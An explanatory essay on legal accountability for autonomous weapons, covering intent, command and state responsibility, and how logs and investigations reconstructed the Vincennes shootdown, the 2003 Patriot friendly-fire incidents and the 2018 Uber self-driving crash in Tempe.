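# Establishing accountability for autonomous weapons: logs, audits and forensic reconstruction

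## What investigators must establish after an autonomous weapon kills

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person activates it. Landmines fit this definition because the person who lays one does not decide who will set it off. So do some newer weapons, such as certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect something to attack. When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, investigators must establish what it did, why it did it, and which people or state are responsible for the deaths. They depend on records made mostly before anyone knew there would be an inquiry.

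The definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how such a weapon works. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar return, and it applies force when the readings match a target profile, which is a generalised description of a class of object, such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. "Selects" refers only to this match. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object triggers the strike, or exactly when and where. The software may use artificial intelligence (AI) but need not. A weapon is not autonomous in this sense just because it steers itself or follows a target that a person has already picked.

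People often confuse autonomous weapons with remotely piloted weapons and decision-support systems. The operator of a remotely piloted weapon looks at an object from a distance and decides to fire at it. Decision-support software proposes, ranks or describes targets, while a person formally decides on the attack. Militaries also talk of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but states have never agreed on these labels as legal categories (Outlook India, 2026).

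For an investigator, autonomous weapons differ from drones and decision-support software in what a human last chose. A drone pilot chose the specific vehicle that was hit, and a targeting officer using decision-support software approved it, perhaps after only a few seconds. The user of an autonomous weapon chose an area, a period of time and a target profile, without ever considering that particular vehicle.

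### A truck carrying pipes

Suppose a brigade commander approves a search for mobile rocket launchers. An operator loads the launcher profile into a loitering munition, draws a search box four kilometres on each side, sets a forty-minute limit and launches it at 14:02. At 14:25 the munition dives onto a flatbed truck loaded with steel irrigation pipes and kills the driver and three farm workers.

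Investigators first need to establish what happened. Fragments may identify the munition, and a bystander's video may fix the time of the strike. Investigators may still have to defend these findings, because the army may deny flying there or blame the enemy. Once they have shown that a particular munition hit a particular truck, they still have to find out why.

Investigators must establish why the weapon attacked its target. If a munition hit a civilian truck carrying pipes, the recognition software may have mistaken the pipes for launch tubes. The operator may have loaded the wrong profile, a software update the week before may have lowered the score required for an attack, or jamming may have corrupted the camera feed. Each of these causes would lead investigators to a different person. A technical cause may also have another cause behind it. If the software did mistake the pipes for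 tubes, an engineer will want to know whether its training images included any civilian trucks with long loads.

Investigators must also establish who is answerable, which no technical finding settles. It could be the operator, the commander, the officials who approved the munition for service, the company's engineers or the state. To choose among them, investigators need to know what each one knew and was supposed to do, and very little of that information is stored in the munition.

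### The kinds of record

A log is a time-stamped record that the system makes while it runs. In the truck case, it might hold the flight path, the software version, the search box, and each detected object and its score. An audit is a check of records, models and procedures against a stated standard by someone other than their user. For instance, an outside engineer might check whether the army tested the recognition software on farm vehicles, as its own rules required. Forensic reconstruction means working out afterward what happened and why, from logs, wreckage, software, imagery and testimony. It is the only method left when the munition kept no log or the army will not hand it over.

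Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the data, software version, settings and people that produced it. A weapon can keep an excellent log and still have poor traceability. For example, if three technicians share one login, the log can show that someone using it changed the attack threshold, but not who.

An interpretable model is one whose actual calculation a person can follow. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a second method produces afterwards, without relying on a readable calculation in the model.

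### Causing harm and being responsible for it

Many people helped cause the four deaths, including whoever labelled the training images and whoever delivered the munition to the brigade, but most of them bear no responsibility. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, separates causation, the factual chain of events, from attribution, a judgement about who ought to bear legal responsibility. To move from causation to attribution, a criminal court needs proof of the person's intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness.

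Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove that anyone broke the law. International humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, forbids making civilians the object of an attack (the principle of distinction). It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated (proportionality), and it requires attackers to take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2022) stresses that proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expected. For example, a commander whose strike on a real launcher killed a shepherd asleep in a ditch may have acted lawfully if every available source had shown no civilians in the field.

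The truck is a harder case because it was never a military target. Lawyers disagree about whether such an honest mistake breaches the principle of distinction. Some read the treaty's ban on making civilians "the object of attack" as covering only deliberate attacks. Others would count a reckless strike as an indiscriminate attack, which the law also prohibits.

Investigators must also establish when the attack began. Opinions differ, but the ICRC argues that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that starts when a human activates the system. The user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. On this view, the decisive evidence in the truck case dates from before 14:02. Investigators would need to find out whether the commander knew that farm traffic used the road and whether anyone had warned the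 brigade about long loads.

### What was in the user's mind

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which the main treaties describe differently. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) covers attacks that a person commits "wilfully". The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires that the person direct the attack "intentionally", and its general rule requires intent and knowledge.

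The operator's liability depends on their state of mind, as four cases show. In the first, the operator uses the munition because they want to kill the farm workers. This is direct intent, the clearest case for conviction. In the second, the operator does not care about the workers but is virtually certain the munition will hit them, and the law treats this near-certainty much as it treats intent. In the third, the operator has read a test report showing that the software often mistakes pipe trucks for launchers, and launches over farmland in the irrigation season anyway. This is recklessness, because the operator foresees a risk and takes it without justification. In the fourth, the operator was supposed to read the report but never opened it, which is negligence.

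The treaties differ on the third operator. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accept that "wilfully" includes recklessness. Bo and colleagues report that many scholars conclude the Rome Statute generally excludes recklessness, and Zamani reads the International Criminal Court's *Katanga* case as confirming this. One court could therefore convict the operator of a war crime while another acquitted them on the same evidence. Negligence is not enough under either treaty. Some states punish it under their own criminal law, and others treat it as a disciplinary or administrative matter.

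To tell the four operators apart, an investigator needs the test report, proof of who opened it, the training record and the weapon's manual. Bo and colleagues add the legal review that states must conduct for new weapons if they have joined the Protocol. Such a review is likely to recommend lawful uses and warn against others, and those recommendations can pass into the manual. If the manual rules out use near civilian roads and the operator launched near one, a prosecutor can use the departure as evidence of knowledge or intent. However, people tend to trust automated systems and monitor them too loosely, so an operator, especially one using an opaque interface, may not have seen the risk.

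Suppose instead that the operator was watching the munition's camera at 14:24 and could have called it off. Whether failing to stop a strike amounts to committing a war crime remains unsettled, and some states and scholars say it does only where national law provides for it. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a court may consider it as evidence of intent. An investigator would still want the console log, to see whether the video link was working and how many seconds the operator had to call off the strike.

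### Commanders, developers and the state

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military leaders answer for crimes that their subordinates commit and that the leaders fail to prevent or punish. Zamani traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that the leader had effective control over the subordinates, failed to take reasonable measures, and knew of the crimes or, in the case of a military commander, should have known. That lower standard for commanders makes the doctrine attractive for autonomous weapons, but the doctrine also requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a munition cannot form an intent. A few lawyers would treat the weapon as something like a subordinate. If they are wrong, and the operator in the truck case committed no crime, a court cannot hold the commander responsible under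 the doctrine. The commander could still be liable for his or her own decision to attack, but the stricter tests of intent and knowledge would then apply.

A court could try the weapon's engineers for aiding a war crime, but the Rome Statute requires them to have acted for the purpose of facilitating it. They may have finished their work years before the war, in separate teams and for a different customer.

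A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and the general rules do not require any individual to be guilty. They also cover omissions. If the army put the munition into service without an adequate legal review, or sent operators out untrained, the state may be in breach even if everyone involved acted honestly. In principle, the conduct of the private firm that wrote the software is not attributable to the state unless the firm worked under the state's instructions or control.

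Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI makes individual responsibility harder to establish but argues that it raises no unique issue for state responsibility. That seems right about the framework, but it does not decide the truck case, because states disagree about what counts as a breach. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm when their autonomous weapons malfunction. State responsibility is also weak in practice, because states need not publish their legal reviews, and other states rarely complain about a neglected review or poor training unless a more basic violation follows.

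*State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* states that the two forms of responsibility operate concurrently. Each test depends on different facts, so investigators need different records for each.

| Legal test | Fact to establish | Records likely to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What the user aimed the weapon at: profile, area, time limit | Mission settings, orders, flight log |
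| Proportionality | The harm and the advantage expected at activation | Pre-strike damage estimate, intelligence then on file |
| Precautions | Which checks were feasible, and which the user made | Surveillance footage, console log, state of the video link |
| Intent, knowledge, recklessness | What the user knew about the weapon's errors and the people nearby | Test reports, manual, training file, messages |
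| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime, the commander's control and knowledge, the steps taken | Orders, incident reports, disciplinary files |
| State responsibility | A breach, and its link to the state | Legal review, training programme, contracts |

Very few of these records come from the weapon. Even a perfect onboard recorder would supply only the mission settings, the flight path and perhaps the camera feed. The rest is paperwork and messages, which the army holds and may have reasons not to release.

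### The accountability gap

An accountability gap opens when unlawful harm occurs but no person meets the legal conditions for responsibility. One cause is unpredictability, because people cannot intend or knowingly accept harm they could not foresee. Another is the division of labour. Suppose an engineer knew that pipes confuse the software, and the commander knew that farmers were moving pipes that week. Neither had a guilty mind, because neither knew both facts. As Bo and colleagues note, users of a weapon may assume that the people who built and tested it acted in good faith, so the commander had no particular reason to ask.

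One reply is that a responsible human always exists. The ICRC says that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human", who remains accountable for judging it lawful. It adds that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it is tantamount to firing blind, and so unlawful from the start. On this view, commanders can hardly excuse themselves by saying they did not understand the system, since using it without that understanding was itself unlawful. But identifying a responsible person does not show that the person had the state of mind a criminal court requires, and the ICRC's paper expressly leaves the difficulty of holding users to account outside its scope.

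The other reply is that the gap lies more in evidence than in law. Helen Stamp, a doctoral researcher at the University of Western Australia, writes in the ILA Reporter that the "truer" gap is whether courts can competently hear such cases. She takes up the idea of a "legally operative explanation", which gives a judge enough information about the system to decide whether someone is liable, without a full account of its neural network. She would supplement the technical specifications with a record of what the developers decided and why. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* likewise lists as one obstacle the difficulty of tracing who programmed, activated or authorised an attack.

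Better evidence would settle many cases. If the files show that the operator had read the warning about pipes, the operator can be tried, at least where recklessness is enough for criminal liability. In the case of the engineer and the commander, though, complete files would show that each knew only half of the relevant facts, which would confirm the gap in responsibility. Even with perfect records, a court cannot convict a merely careless operator under the Rome Statute. Where nobody knew enough, the choice is between state responsibility and a change in the law.

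Zamani collects several proposals for such a change. Paola Gaeta would treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary through which a person with sufficient control and foresight commits the crime. Her *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether the strike can count as an act of the weapon itself. Luciano Floridi favours collective liability for people who design, deploy or supervise such systems while aware of foreseeable harm. Gabriel Hallevy would let the system itself bear criminal liability, much as a corporation can. Hallevy's proposal is hard to reconcile with the principle, already agreed by governments, that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

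### Collecting evidence and assessing it

Laura Bruun, one of the SIPRI authors, divides an investigator's work into collecting evidence and assessing it in an article for Just Security, an online forum on law and security. Investigators have to obtain logs, intelligence, footage, weapon fragments and testimony. They also have to decide whether this evidence proves malice, a technical glitch, or a systemic failure that nobody in particular intended.

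Digital systems can record far more of the minutes before a strike than a soldier will remember, and auditors can examine an algorithm afterwards. But with machine learning, investigators may see the inputs and outputs but be unable to reconstruct the steps between them.

Bruun expects more of the difficulty to lie in assessment, and the truck case supports this. Even with every log available, someone has to decide whether the mistake was a permissible risk, an accident nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or harm that a careful user would have foreseen and prevented. Critics have long accused states of choosing "accident" too readily. The decision depends on what the users had reason to know and on who was supposed to know what, which is hard to establish when programmers determine part of the outcome long before launch. Bruun also thinks harm involving AI is more likely to come from poor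 training, thin testing or over-reliance on certain data than from one person's misconduct. If so, an inquiry that looks only for war criminals will often miss the cause, and investigators should look harder at the responsibility of the state.

Boulanin and Bo (2023) address similar concerns in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, which advises governments, who have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes. The paper recommends that states specify what users must be able to foresee and do, because investigators need that standard to judge users' conduct. It also recommends that states define who does what, when, and where each role ends. In the truck case, this would have made someone responsible for passing the engineer's warning to the brigade, and that person would have been answerable for failing to do so.

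Boulanin and Bo would make traceability a legal requirement for autonomous weapons and prohibit any technical feature that prevents investigators from tracing the cause of an incident. According to them, current target recognition uses unexplainable machine learning, and the prohibition could cover it. An army might then have to replace its recognition system with one that makes more mistakes but can explain them, and more people might be killed in error. Whether armies face this tradeoff depends on how accurate interpretable models can be on the images a weapon's sensors produce.

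## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns: recorded data against the crew's account

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai. Many of the ship's crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's computers recorded the aircraft climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it.

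The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, decided to fire and turned the firing key himself, so the ship was not an autonomous weapon. But he could not see the aircraft and relied entirely on the ship's sensors and his crew's reports. The case therefore tests how much a good machine record can establish about a human decision.

Most of the evidence on the Vincennes comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). People usually call it the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The Pentagon published a censored text in August 1988, and a much fuller one is now public.

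### What the ship recorded

Aegis, the ship's combat system, connects a long-range radar to computers that number and track each aircraft and control the ship's missiles. In 1988 its large screens showed where each aircraft was but could not show its altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to select it at a console and compare successive altitude readings.

Aegis also interrogates an aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers with a code. Only military aircraft normally answer in Mode II, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The control tower at Bandar Abbas had told the Airbus to transmit Mode III, code 6760.

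Magnetic tapes stored data from the radar and from the tracking and weapons computers. Two days after the shootdown, a courier took them to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, which copied them, losing less than 1% of one non-critical tape. Its analysts extracted the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and transponder replies second by second, along with the buttons operators had pressed at many of the consoles. Fogarty's team merged this data with testimony, written logs and radio recordings into a single timeline, and underlined every event that came from the tapes.

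The Airbus took off at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian small boats. At 06:50 one of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded distance | Recorded altitude | Recorded speed and course | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles | 900 ft | 210° | Mode III, but code 6675; several people thought they heard a report of F-14s |
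| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | 232 knots, 202° | One operator recalled Mode III, as recorded |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | 303 knots, 203° | The crew radioed a warning that quoted these figures |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | 334 knots, 206° | Mode II, code 1100, "possible F-14"; altitude 9,000 ft |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | 350 knots, 207° | One operator recalled 8,000 ft and descending; an officer saw a slow climb and called out that it might be an airliner |
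| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | 360 knots, 210° | Two operators recalled a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | 371 knots | Recollections ranged from 11,000 ft down to 7,700 ft |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 ft | 380 knots, 211° | 7,800 ft, 445 knots and descending; another operator recalled 6,000 to 7,000 ft |

Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile hit 38 seconds later, when the Airbus was eight miles away at 13,500 feet. The Airbus's recorded course had stayed between 202 and 211 degrees, although Rogers's air-warfare adviser recalled it veering towards a nearby American frigate. The Airbus was about three miles from the centre line of an airway 20 miles wide.

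Nearly ten hours after the shootdown, the Vincennes's written report still described the aircraft as descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and emitting a Mode II signal. Witnesses on the frigate USS Sides had seen it climbing through about 11,000 feet, and two of them thought it was a pilgrim flight. The tapes let Fogarty check both crews' accounts instead of having to choose between them.

The tapes also suggest where one of the false altitudes came from. A supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. It passed through roughly that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell toward the sea, so the supervisor had apparently remembered a correct altitude but assigned it to the wrong time.

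### The Mode II signal

The identification supervisor on the Vincennes had seen a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Two other operators recalled the same code. The tapes contain no such reply from the airliner, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped to send one.

The absence of a Mode II signal from the tapes does not prove that the operators imagined it, because the supervisor had read the signal on a separate device whose readings did not always reach the tracking computers. Snopes, the fact-checking site, states that no console showed a Mode II signal, but the tapes do not establish that.

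Fogarty's explanation depends on how the device worked. An operator set it to receive signals from a particular distance, and that setting did not change as the aircraft moved. The tapes showed that the supervisor selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the device was still receiving signals from near the airfield as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far over the sea, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. Nobody identified that aircraft, but the account fits both the tapes and the testimony, and it makes the supervisor's mistake understandable.

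### The descent that never happened

The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track details to the senior officers. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the findings and concluded that the coordinator's display would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily.

Because the tapes and the testimony disagreed, Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator may have read out the distance, which was falling, and others may have heard it as altitude, or that he may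 have confused the two numbers on his screen.

The tapes show that the aircraft's altitude was rising, but they would look the same whether the coordinator misread a number, misspoke or saw what he expected to see. The ship's voice recorder captured certain radio circuits but not the internal circuit he was using, so his words are known only from testimony.

Rogers's actions are poorly recorded too. Dahlgren could not extract data from the display system that served the captain, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer. The finding that Rogers kept his screen on the small boats therefore depends on testimony. So does the finding that his adviser passed on reports of a descent without checking the altitude readout in front of him. The adviser said he had "no reason to doubt" the men who made the reports.

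The tapes also recorded mistakes at the other consoles. One operator pressed a button to request a guidance radar more than twenty times without success, because the anti-air warfare coordinator, who had to authorise it, had not completed the sequence. The coordinator pressed "Engage" four times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon, and found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. Rogers had certified him for the post, but he had not finished the formal qualification.

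Rogers later listed sixteen indications that the aircraft was hostile. The tapes contradict some of them (the aircraft was not descending) and support others (it was closing on the ship and gaining speed). But they don't show whether Rogers was thinking about the F-14s that had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, or the intelligence warning of an attack over the July 4th weekend. His legal position depends largely on what he believed, because the legal tests concern intent and knowledge.

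Even the reviewers who had all the evidence disagreed about why the captain fired. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report determined the decision. Investigators estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire.

### Who answered for it, and what the report left out

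Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. Crist rejected that recommendation and censured one officer, whose name was redacted. Crist was then ordered to withdraw the censure, in a memorandum that appears in another release of the US Department of Defense file. When Crowe and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, presented the findings in August 1988, they announced that no officer or sailor would face discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility, because its boats had started the gun battle and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it.

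Critics have long complained that the inquiry protected the Navy. Central Command investigated its own operation. Crist, who commanded the forces involved, appointed Fogarty, the command's director of policy and plans, to investigate. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' oral histories, John Buche, then an official in the State Department bureau that handled the diplomatic consequences, remembered the government as being in "full damage-control mode".

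The two versions of the Fogarty report give the complaint some support. The fuller one includes a finding that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. The 1988 text blanks out that finding and the rules of engagement, which allowed such an entry only in pursuit of attackers who still posed an imminent threat. It does print the crew's radio warnings to the airliner, which said the ship was operating in international waters. In 1992 John Barry and Roger Charles accused the Pentagon of a cover-up in "Sea of Lies", a Newsweek article.

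The censors also removed the failed button presses and one entry from a puzzling sequence about track numbers. The Vincennes first called the Airbus 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides had given it. About three minutes later the British warship HMS Manchester reported a friendly strike aircraft, more than 100 miles away, as 4474. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, when the system showed that aircraft at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of his colleagues later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though it never exceeded about 385.

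Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the airliner's track number, but his opinions do not consider the reuse of its old number, 4474. The speeds may match by coincidence, since the altitude does not fit what the two men remembered. The 1988 text still includes the change of number and the five-second selection, so a careful reader could have noticed that 4474 was back in use. It leaves out the Manchester's report, which explains how the number came to be reused.

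Fogarty never had the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, which the United States requested from Iran through diplomatic channels.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output, does not describe the Vincennes well. Aegis had the correct altitude, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, US Army crews trusted incorrect output from Patriot, an air-defence system that detects incoming aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors to them.

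Late on 22 March, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams of the Royal Air Force (RAF) were returning in a Tornado from Iraq to a base in Kuwait. As they began their descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them. They interrogated the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Both airmen died instantly.

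The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The board found that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its programmed criteria were very broad. They covered the flight profiles of the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the Patriot crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing.

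The Patriot battery and the Tornado both had identification problems. Coalition aircraft could identify themselves with an encrypted code, Mode 4, or an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but its crew had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado responded to neither mode. Ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before take-off, and the board was satisfied that the navigator had not switched it off. The board considered a power supply failure that triggered no cockpit warning the most likely explanation, and recommended more research.

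The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the weapon was choosing targets. Better contact with headquarters would probably have helped the crew recognise the track as friendly.

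On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The system had tracked White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements in the campaign.

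### What the Patriot inquiries recovered

The British board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It praised the US Army for sharing information openly, and thought it could not have formed such an accurate picture otherwise. Even so, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes twelve months of delay to the wait for a technical study of the Tornado's transponder and to difficulty in getting American data in a format that British systems could use.

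The main American study is harder to assess because the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published only a short summary of its review of Patriot's performance, and the full report is classified. MIT Technology Review quotes the panel's finding that the "operating protocol was largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system. SpaceNews adds that identification equipment had performed poorly and that the Army could not combine Patriot's data with that of other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If the Army already knew of the defect, an inquiry into responsibility would need to establish who decided not to fix it.

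In the Tornado case, the computer's output and the crew's account agree. The computer displayed an anti-radiation missile, and the crew believed they were shooting at one. A recording of the screen would show that they had not misread it, but not whether anyone had doubted the symbol or why they might have suppressed that doubt. The British board had to approach that question through the crew's training. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled them on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

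This evidence makes automation bias a plausible explanation, but it concerns Patriot crews in general and cannot establish what one operator was thinking at a given moment. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes both shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures, which seems fair.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to play a greater part in choosing targets. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot battery had waited, but the Vincennes shootdown suggests that giving operators a greater role may not be enough. The ship's officers had more information than the Patriot crew and more control over the decision, and they still misidentified the aircraft. A greater role helps only if operators have a second source to check against and enough time to use it.

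The British summary lists eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the missing codes. It does not name anyone who chose the criteria, approved them for use in Iraq or should have delivered the codes. Those decisions predated the engagement, so the names would be in design files, approvals and message traffic rather than in a recording of the battery's last minute. The board could still judge the criteria because people had written them down as rules, whereas a system that learns its categories from examples has no such list to inspect.

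## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a full log of a learning system's perception

Even when a system has learned its categories from examples, investigators can examine its moment-by-moment output if the software kept a record and its owner hands it over. Few public investigations of a death include such a record. One that does is the investigation into the death of Elaine Herzberg, 49. A self-driving test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

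Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which drove the car along routes the company had mapped in advance. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much as an operator might supervise a weapon that selects its own targets.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, spent 20 months on the case. Most of what follows comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its supporting *Vehicle Automation Report*.

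### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted where the object would go, and planned the car's movements accordingly. Herzberg was crossing from the left, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Result |
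|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
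| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around it is no longer possible; a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

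The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only for a planned right turn at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How the software lost her track

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, meaning the earlier positions where the sensors had detected it. Each label except "other" could have a typical goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal would normally be to continue along that lane. The software treated an "other" object as stationary.

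Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but after each change the software had only one position, which is not enough to calculate speed or direction. When a label lasted long enough to build up a little history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or cyclist normally would. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

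A correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian.

The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision needed more than this, the software suppressed braking for a second while it rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

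The delay probably did not determine whether the car hit Herzberg. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching full permitted strength took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had started braking immediately within those limits. The software had to predict her path sooner, but it repeatedly discarded the record of her previous positions that it needed to do so.

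### What the log left open

Investigators could tell from the log that the car had detected Herzberg well before it hit her. In the forward camera's video, however, she emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact, and within days Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Four nights after the crash, at the same hour, an officer drove the same car towards a colleague holding a bicycle and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators found that the road was considerably better lit than it looked on the video.

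The log came from Uber, which also produced a playback of the sensor data at the NTSB's request. Volvo's factory-fitted recorders confirmed the car's speed and movement, but no independent device recorded the labels. The labels were embarrassing for Uber, so there is little reason to suspect the company altered them, but investigators had no second copy to compare them with.

Investigators also could not learn from the log why the labels kept changing. Engineers had written the rules about goals, history and braking, and Uber could explain them. The labels came from perception software, and the NTSB says only that identifying objects is a challenging task for any automated driving system. A reader can therefore trace how the labels led to the collision, but not how the software produced them from sensor data. Uber later ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, which labelled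 Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. The company had changed so much by then that the test does not show which changes mattered.

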